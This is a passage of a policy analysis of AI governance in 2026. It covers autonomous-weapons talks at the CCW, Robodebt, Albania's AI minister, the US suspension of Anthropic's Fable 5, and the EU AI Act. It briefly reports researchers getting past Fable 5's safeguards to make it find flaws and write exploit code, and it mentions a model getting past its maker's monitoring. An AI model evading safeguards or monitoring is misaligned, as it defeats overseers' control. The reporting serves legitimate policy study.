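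Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. These remarks are compatible with a dialogue, but they give little sign that the two governments were about to negotiate limits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, put the agreement in the context of the rivalry between the two countries.

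The incident channel is the more practical of the two measures. Suppose an AI agent running on American servers breaks into a Chinese bank. The Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack, and an early call from Washington could prevent retaliation. This would work only if both sides had already agreed on what counts as an incident, who makes the call and what evidence the caller provides. The announcement settled none of this and gave no starting date, as the Greek technology magazine InfoCom (2026) pointed out. By comparison, the June 1963 memorandum establishing a hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union specified the telegraph circuits and the cities they would pass through, and the line was working by the end of August.

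An incident channel does not verify anything, so neither country could safely stop training on the strength of it. The dialogue could help with the other condition in the earlier model of the race, a shared fear of catastrophe, because regular talks between officials and scientists might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer. So far the talks have produced only general statements, including those the two presidents made about AI in Shenzhen in November.

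### Slow procedure and refusal

Norway and the United States both signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, and two years later neither has ratified it. Their delays call for different remedies. Norway promised to apply the convention to private companies, which suggests that it wants the treaty and has not finished the formalities. A firm date from its parliament would end that delay. Better procedures would not, however, bring in an American administration that does not want to be bound.

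Most of the time-saving devices in treaty law address delays like Norway's. If the convention had needed only one ratification, it could have taken effect within months of the EU's joining, but it would have bound only the EU, which already had the AI Act. Provisional application would have achieved about as much. Procedure at the United Nations was fairly quick. The Assembly appointed the panel's members less than six months after creating the panel, and the United States objected to the Assembly acting at all.

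Governments can also disagree about what rules are for. The supporters of Russia's resolution want a larger share of AI, while the Finnish and Norwegian statement prioritises control of the most dangerous models but also mentions access. A framework convention might combine the two by giving poorer countries aid and technology in return for their support on safety. Negotiators in the pandemic talks tried a similar bargain over vaccines and are still stuck on it. Hoxtell, who saw how much even like-minded governments had to give up to reach a binding text, doubts that the UN's wider membership will soon agree on meaningful AI regulation.

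A government that dislikes a treaty can ask for more time instead of saying no, so observers can't always tell refusal from slowness. Chumakov accused Western countries of this tactic, and the Commission openly used its lack of a mandate to hold up the Council of Europe's talks. One useful sign is whether a reluctant government names terms it would accept. In Strasbourg, the United States offered to sign a treaty that left each country to decide how to treat companies, but it named no acceptable terms for the UN panel in February 2026.

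Past treaties are a poor guide to how long a refusal will last, because their record mostly covers the time after governments started negotiating. A refusal can also end abruptly, because it depends on who is in office and what they fear. Within about two years, the United States signed a binding AI treaty, let the UN create its panel by consensus, voted against appointing the panel's members, and then agreed to a dialogue with China.

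## Talks on decisions that machines may never make

Diplomats have spent longer on the narrow question of whether a state may let a machine decide to kill than on any other question about AI. Governments have discussed it in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. After more than twelve years, they have not agreed to negotiate a binding rule.

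An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike, so a drone is not autonomous if a soldier flies it by remote control and chooses when to fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a soldier who uses an autonomous weapon, such as a drone sent over a valley to destroy any tank it finds, may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. Each such attack hands a decision to a machine, and nobody can reverse the result.

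### Twelve years of meetings

The convention's parties held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which began work in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Russia, the United States and China could all accept the principles because they required no state to give up a weapon.

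The group also considered what form any new rules should take. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists the options as a treaty, a political declaration, technical guidance on existing law, or no new measures, but states could not agree on one. The Turkish site Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reports that Russia, India and the United States were among those opposing a new treaty at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, although 68 states had called for a legal instrument.

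In 2023 the parties got around the disagreement by telling the group to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so diplomats could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. More meeting days would have helped with the drafting, but they would not have persuaded governments that wanted no new law.

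### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Most of the states seeking new rules favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, shows how this might work. It prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that nobody could use in compliance with the law of war, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires.

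For the remaining weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. People should be able to switch the system off in time, and it should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission. A ship's automatic gun that fires only at incoming missiles would probably meet these conditions, but a drone that roamed a city for a week looking for lorries probably would not.

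These prohibitions add less than they seem to, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and the first prohibition largely repeats that rule. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends also prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. That would make targeting people a decision that machines may never make. The December draft does not include this prohibition and only advises states to restrict the weapons to military objects.

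The draft also treats human control mainly as a means of obeying the law. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful to civilians. If that proved true, this legal reason for human control would weaken, but people who think a machine should never decide a person's death, however accurate it is, would still object. Estlund's distinction between expertise and authority applies here, because being better at choosing targets does not give a machine the right to choose them.

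### What consensus removed

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Alabama Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A government that would be content with no text can therefore demand deletions in return for not objecting. In March 2026, Belgium warned of a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF.

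Much of that happened in the final week. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text agreed in September 2026 |
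|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Significant changes to a system's mission | A human must intervene | No such requirement |
| Modified weapons | States should review them again | No such requirement |
| Ethics | Commanders should consider it | No reference |
| Design and development | Developers must take the rules into account | No reference |

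The final text left out a draft's recognition, from June 2026, of the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. It kept a working definition of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and the principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Austria still considered the text a solid basis for negotiation. The United States also praised the result but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies.

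While states remain free to build the weapons, the consensus rule protects the builders, as a unanimity rule for banning superintelligence would.

### What the 2026 conference decided

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties ready to negotiate by August 2026, just over half of the total. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the Seventh Review Conference in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). After talks through the final night, the conference gave up on a mandate for a binding treaty shortly before five in the morning on 21 November because of Russia's objections, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

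The conference gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding, which means the discussion continues during those two years rather than being put off. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), both the conference's president, Julien Thorneycroft, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, describe a two-year process to write an instrument. Nakamitsu wanted work to begin the following Monday.

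The group must now develop an instrument instead of a list of elements, which goes a little further than its old task. But the parties have still not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and each can block the result. The weapons talks have already lasted longer than the high seas working group's nine years without settling whether there should be a treaty.

The military powers object for different reasons. In September Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to control its own weapons. The United States asked for several more years of work, with additional meetings and technical subgroups, and in November it hesitated to accept a binding protocol. India wanted to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Israel stressed that the September report left open what form an agreement would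 take.

According to the Guardian report, China and Iran supported a protocol or were open to one. China risks little by being open to a protocol while Russia is certain to object. In a 2018 position paper, China had also described the weapons to be banned so narrowly that a system would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A ban on those terms might not cover most of the weapons China plans. The Guardian report also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, which is compatible with wanting a non-binding result.

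### The case for a forum that can vote

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its votes show that few governments oppose action. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states supported a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Support stayed almost level while the resolutions became more demanding. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the convention's parties to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to the Red Cross, the 2026 resolution called for negotiations on an instrument.

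Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed moving the negotiations to the General Assembly or to an independent process of willing states. Besides the Ottawa landmine ban, campaigners point to the treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway began separate talks on them in February 2007, and governments adopted a ban in May 2008 that entered into force in August 2010. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it. The parties to the CCW have not agreed on a new limit on a weapon for about 30 years, though in 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing explosives left after wars.

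Even some governments that want new rules prefer to stay in the existing forum. South Africa supports a mandate to negotiate but fears that rival forums would deepen the divisions. Singapore argues that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons.

That objection is serious, but it is weaker for armed drones than for long-range missiles, because many countries can buy or build a drone. A treaty among 120 of them would restrain many possible users and could limit exports, even if Russia stayed out. The willing states could prepare such a treaty over the next two years and open it for signature if the expert group fails again. They would lose little by doing so, because negotiating by consensus has so far produced no binding rule.

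### Disputes over definitions, control and verification

For most of the talks, states had no agreed description of the weapons. The United States had considered a definition unnecessary because the law of war covers every weapon, but acknowledged in 2024 that the lack of an agreed one was increasing disagreement among states over what the talks should produce.

The September 2026 definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on its last day that the definition also depends on who chooses the target. An attack falls outside the definition if officers choose a particular enemy formation and fire a missile that guides itself there, but inside it if they tell a drone to attack any tank in a district, because the drone then selects the tank.

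Campaigners originally asked for "meaningful human control", broadly meaning that a person should understand an attack well enough to judge it and be able to stop it. The drafts dropped the word "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the underlying dispute over whether a person can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects its target. Türkiye stated that the agreed wording does not require constant direct control. On that interpretation, a commander who sets the limits on Monday could be said to control a strike on Thursday. An officer who fires an artillery shell also loses control of it, but the shell follows a predictable path and does not select its target.

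Verification is weaker still, because the December 2025 draft provides for no international inspectors. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and states could choose whether to exchange information about legal reviews. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already carry out such reviews. The United States and Türkiye have not joined that protocol. Türkiye insisted that the September text does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

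Inspectors would face a hard task even if states admitted them, because a software update could, within hours, let a drone that had needed a pilot choose its own targets, with no visible change to the aircraft. Anews points out that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

### Promises between presidents

Leaders have moved faster on nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after their governments' first formal talks on AI, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's account of the meeting and China's official summary both include this affirmation.

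The two presidents could agree quickly because neither gave anything up. Neither government had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles on its own, and the statement didn't require them to define control or admit inspectors. It also covers only the final decision. If an AI system warned of incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would formally control the decision but depend on the system for most of the relevant information.

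A broader demand, for human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, met more resistance. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not.

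In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who only switches on a swarm of drones is involved. The Guardian reported that American officials cited the presidents' discussion of human control in the same week that Washington hesitated over a binding treaty in Geneva.

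| Commitment | What was written down | What binds | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | A sentence in the White House account, echoed in China's | Nothing in law | Almost nothing, because command systems are secret |
| General Assembly on nuclear command, December 2025 | A full resolution | Nothing in law | How each state voted |
| Expert group's elements, September 2026 | An agreed text | Only the existing law that it restates | Whatever states choose to disclose |
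| Review Conference, November 2026 | A two-year mandate | No duty to reach agreement | Whether the group produces an instrument |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Nothing on military decisions in the published statements | Nothing in law | Nothing |

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A definition based on ability suits general-purpose AI, which has no fixed purpose. But almost any capable model could help choose targets if someone connected it to a weapon, so a definition based on ability alone would cover too many models. A workable rule would also need to specify either a capability threshold or the decision that a model may not make.

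The dispute over control applies almost unchanged to AI in public administration. A ministry could set the rules for an AI system once, let it decide thousands of benefits claims, and call this human control in the sense that Türkiye accepts. The agreed principle on accountability could also apply to the ministry. It would make officials answerable for the decisions but would not stop them from handing those decisions to the system.

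The claim that existing law is enough is weaker for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. Diplomats can apply long-established rules about civilians and military targets to a new weapon, but no comparable body of international law covers the training of a frontier model. Verification may be easier for frontier AI, because training needs large data centres and specialised chips, while a drone's autonomy can depend on software that fits on a small computer.

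Leaving a consensus forum would also achieve less for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. A majority of states could restrict many users of autonomous weapons without Russia's agreement, but a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most leading AI developers. A ban on autonomous weapons adopted in 2030 could still save lives after years of their use, as the landmine ban did, but a rule requiring permission to build superintelligence has to be in force before anyone builds it.

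## How national governments authorise machine decisions and frontier models

Governments can make rules at home even when they cannot agree on a treaty. Several have for years let machines make routine decisions, mostly in tax and welfare, under statutes that define what the machine may decide. Government approval of frontier model releases is newer and much less orderly. In the summer of 2026 the US government stopped one company's models and delayed another's, although Congress had passed no law on approving AI models.

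### Laws that let a machine decide for the state

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, allows an authority to leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law leaves the outcome to her, for example whether to order the demolition of an illegally built shed. She has a margin of assessment when courts will only partly review how she applies a legal standard, as when she marks a state examination.

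The German tax code has a version of the rule. A tax office can assess a simple return without any official seeing it, but the return leaves the automatic procedure if the taxpayer adds an explanation in a special field of the form.

These laws give machines little power to decide, because parliament has already fixed the outcome of each case. Advanced AI would be most useful in cases that need judgement, which the rule excludes. However, Section 35a is an ordinary statute, so a later law could let a machine exercise discretion in some field, though legislators would have to vote for it.

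Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if the automation is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In cases of contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

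The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it, even though they formally made the loan decision.

Under Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make any decision she could make, and each decision then legally counts as hers. The Migration Act has a similar clause. Unlike the German rule, neither Act has a general exclusion for discretionary decisions.

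Without such a clause, a machine's output may have no legal effect. In 2018 Australia's Federal Court considered a letter, produced from a computer template, that seemed to release a man from the interest on his tax debt. A majority of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The man therefore still owed the interest, even though he had paid the sum stated in the letter.

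### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the limits of such a clause. The government had long compared the incomes that welfare recipients reported with their tax records. Staff investigated apparent discrepancies by hand, sometimes asking employers for payslips, and dealt with about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and reached full scale in September 2016. It used a computer to start the cases, up to 20,000 a week. Recipients had to explain the discrepancies themselves, often for work done years before. If they could not, the system spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

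Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June while earning nothing. The system would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she was on benefits. It would then calculate that she had been overpaid, although every report she made was true.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual average was not evidence of fortnightly earnings. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging would need new legislation, but the government went ahead without it. The clause on computer decisions did not authorise averaging, because it gave the computer's decisions the same force as an official's, and an official had no power to claim a debt without evidence that it existed.

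The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The government was slow to correct the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that a debt calculated by averaging had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and it continued to rely on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It announced refunds in May 2020. A royal commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, more than ten years after its own lawyers' warning.

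People could appeal throughout, but each successful appeal cancelled only one debt. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so the next person to receive a letter would not have known that Carney had already rejected the method. Individual appeals are a weak check on a machine that repeats the same error hundreds of thousands of times, unless somebody has a duty to act on the first successful appeal.

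Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not anything a developer would now call AI. A more sophisticated system might have estimated fortnightly earnings far better, but officials would still have needed a law allowing them to claim money based on its estimates. From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and companies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computers make or help to make. People will be able to learn from these policies that a computer is involved, but not whether the law authorises its use.

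### Albania's AI minister

Unlike Robodebt, which had real power over people without legal authority, Albania's Diella has had a grand title but very little legal power. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced Diella as the world's first AI minister and said it would award all public contracts. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports the promise that tenders would become "100%" free of corruption, one of the EU's main demands of Albania, which hopes to join by 2030. Rama told the New York Times that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals.

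The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. It gave Diella no power of its own to award contracts, so in law Albania had authorised its prime minister to operate a piece of software. The government published no details of how people would supervise Diella.

According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the state's information technology agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, a year after the appointment, investigators were examining that agency over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegations do not show that anyone manipulated Diella, but they weaken Rama's argument that a machine is safe from corruption because it has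 no friends, since the people who choose its data and instructions may have friends to favour.

Diella is also the subject of a lawsuit by the actress Anila Bisha, whose face it uses. She had agreed to lend her likeness to a virtual assistant on a government website, but not to a minister, and is asking for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed, Τα Νέα reported in March 2026. Rama was still promoting Diella at the UN General Assembly on 25 September. By then, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he was calling it an "instrument" for making public services more accessible and the state more accountable, which is closer to its legal position than "minister".

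### The American order and the Fable 5 shutdown

Concerns about cybersecurity led the United States government to consider reviewing frontier models. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House responded by drafting an executive order on reviewing such models before release. The draft gave the government 90 days' access to each model. President Trump was due to sign the order in May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One concern, according to Lawfare, a journal of law and national security, was that voluntary review could become licensing.

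Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide, through classified tests, which models are skilled enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may select those partners together with officials. By its own terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thought officials had treated it unfairly could not sue under the order.

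A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. At 5.21 pm on 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

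The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and had made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government never published its evidence. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only after "begging" the company for hours to work with them.

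Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations.

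Meanwhile, OpenAI had been showing the government its GPT-5.6 model for about a month. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to around 20 companies that officials had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to release it in stages, but not to have the government approve each customer. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It released the model publicly on 9 July, after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

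### Is it licensing?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, who works for a liberal think tank, gives his reasons at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the steps together let the administration set the standard a model must meet, choose who may use it early and decide when the public gets it, although no single step created a licence. The directive against Anthropic showed every other developer what might follow a refusal. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited release that it did not want.

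Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who usually oppose regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as a disguised system of preapproval.

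The administration denies that it authorises model releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies, and cited the order's ban on mandatory licensing.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force on developers |
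|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on early access | None; it instructs agencies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Binding until 30 June |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None |
| 4 August | Officials show selected companies the framework for future reviews | None; companies may decline |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | None |
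| 3 December | Officials and the signatories set dates for carrying it out | None |

The official has a good legal case. Only one of the six steps bound a developer, and it restricted a model already on sale. The evidence that OpenAI was coerced is circumstantial. The company said it was cooperating because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release, and it had its own reasons to want the government's goodwill.

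But by late June, a firm deciding whether to release a model could see what would happen if it ignored officials. Conner's description fits that summer well. If anything, the companies were worse off than licence holders. A licence gives its holder a right to sell that the state can withdraw only on legal grounds, whereas OpenAI waited for officials and, by the White House's own account, received no permission it could later rely on.

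### A framework the public cannot read

The June order gave agencies until August to design a process for voluntary reviews. They did so, but the White House decided to show the process only to selected companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. Other firms may decline to take part because they do not know what the reviews involve, according to Semafor. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the process. The administration had not done so by mid-October, when Conner wrote in Lawfare.

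Governments have a reasonable case for keeping tests for dangerous cyber skills secret, because publishing them could help people pass or misuse them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She points out that export rules have handled this problem for decades. The government published the encryption key length that triggered controls, so companies knew whether the rule covered their products, but it kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish a threshold for AI models and keep the tests secret.

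If a government doesn't publish its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it made a decision for security reasons or as a favour. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the party denied access would have no decision to read or challenge under the current process.

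One known feature of the framework is its odd exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary arrangement was never the right tool for China's open models. That is true, but it means officials concentrate on models whose makers can switch them off and don't review releases that nobody can take back.

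### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for all AI, is one page long. Each signatory promises internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to receive the reports. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as allowing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

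Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets no common testing method or auditor. A company could therefore keep its promise whether its auditor spends months trying to make a model escape its controls or just reads the company's own test reports.

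The 31 December deadline for safety teams and auditors makes the Accord more concrete. CNA reports that each company will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. If an auditor then finds that a model can get past its maker's monitoring, the auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to ensure the problem is fixed. But the Accord gives no outsider the power to delay the release.

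Keeping a promise made outside any statute can also create legal trouble for companies. The accord's signatories are to meet regularly to set standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Congress could protect such cooperation by statute if it wanted companies to slow down together.

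### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act requires checks before sale for some systems, but it does not require permission to release a general-purpose model.

| What the rule covers | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses, such as some forms of social scoring | No sale or use | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
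| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare | Assessment before sale | December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | Assessment as part of the product's own approval | August 2028 |

The rules for high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to later dates, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

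"Assessment" usually means that the developer checks its own system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and registers the system. An independent body must take part for many medical devices and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Even then, the process is closer to certification than to political approval, because the body checks only whether the product meets the rules, not whether society should want it.

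The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim welfare benefits, but a European Robodebt might still not need an assessment. The Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce an output, and it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual income by 26.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not have to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing the model. Developers of open models above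 the threshold have the same duties, so the EU does not share the American framework's gap on open models.

A small company selling software that reads medical scans may therefore need an outside body's certificate, while the developer of a frontier model only has to notify, test and document. The rules differ because an assessor can check whether scan-reading software finds tumours, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to check it against. The Commission can later order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk. This statutory power resembles the one the Commerce Department improvised in June.

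### Speed and consent compared

Judged by the same six standards, the cases look very different.

| Case | Speed | Legal basis | Representation | Publicity | Appeal | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German automated decisions | Instant in each case; each new field needs a law | Statute | Parliament votes | Published rules | Objection, then the courts | Officials can correct a decision |
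| Robodebt | Quick to start, over four years to stop | None for averaged debts | Elected ministers, but no vote on averaging | The government kept its legal advice secret | One debt at a time | Refunds, but no remedy for much of the distress |
| Diella | Weeks from idea to announcement | A decree about the prime minister's duties | An elected government | Much publicity, little detail | Ordinary courts | The government can switch it off |
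| Fable 5 shutdown | Three days after release | Export-control law, used in a new way | A president's officials; no voice for foreigners | No published evidence or criteria | Very limited | Lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Two weeks' delay | None claimed | The same | OpenAI disclosed the limits; officials gave no criteria | No formal decision to challenge | OpenAI can withdraw the model |
| White House Accord | One day to sign | None | The president and six companies | Published text | None | A company can simply stop complying |
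| EU AI Act | Over three years to pass | Statute | Parliament and 27 governments | Published rules | National and EU courts | The Commission can order a recall |

Companies have little scope to appeal the Fable 5 directive because the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

Executive action was the fastest route. Officials stopped Fable 5 within three days of its release, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process, after ChatGPT appeared during their debate. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for a legislature would have been reckless.

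The executive route gave the people affected no way to judge the decision, either themselves or through a representative. Congress did not choose the standard, and the public never saw it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access from open politics into national security. Trump's election gives his officials' acts some democratic authority, but the ministers who ran Robodebt were also elected, so an election does not by itself let people judge a particular decision.

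A legislature can avoid much of this choice by approving fast action in advance. The Atlantic Council's proposal would require officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model. They would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Center for American Progress also wants a temporary power to restrict models, with access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

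The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because the published facts show no broad harm. But the law would need to cover imminent as well as "ongoing" harm, so that officials could act before a model disabled a power grid. It would also need to exempt the regulator from some of the usual rule-making procedure, or the thresholds would be out of date before they took effect.

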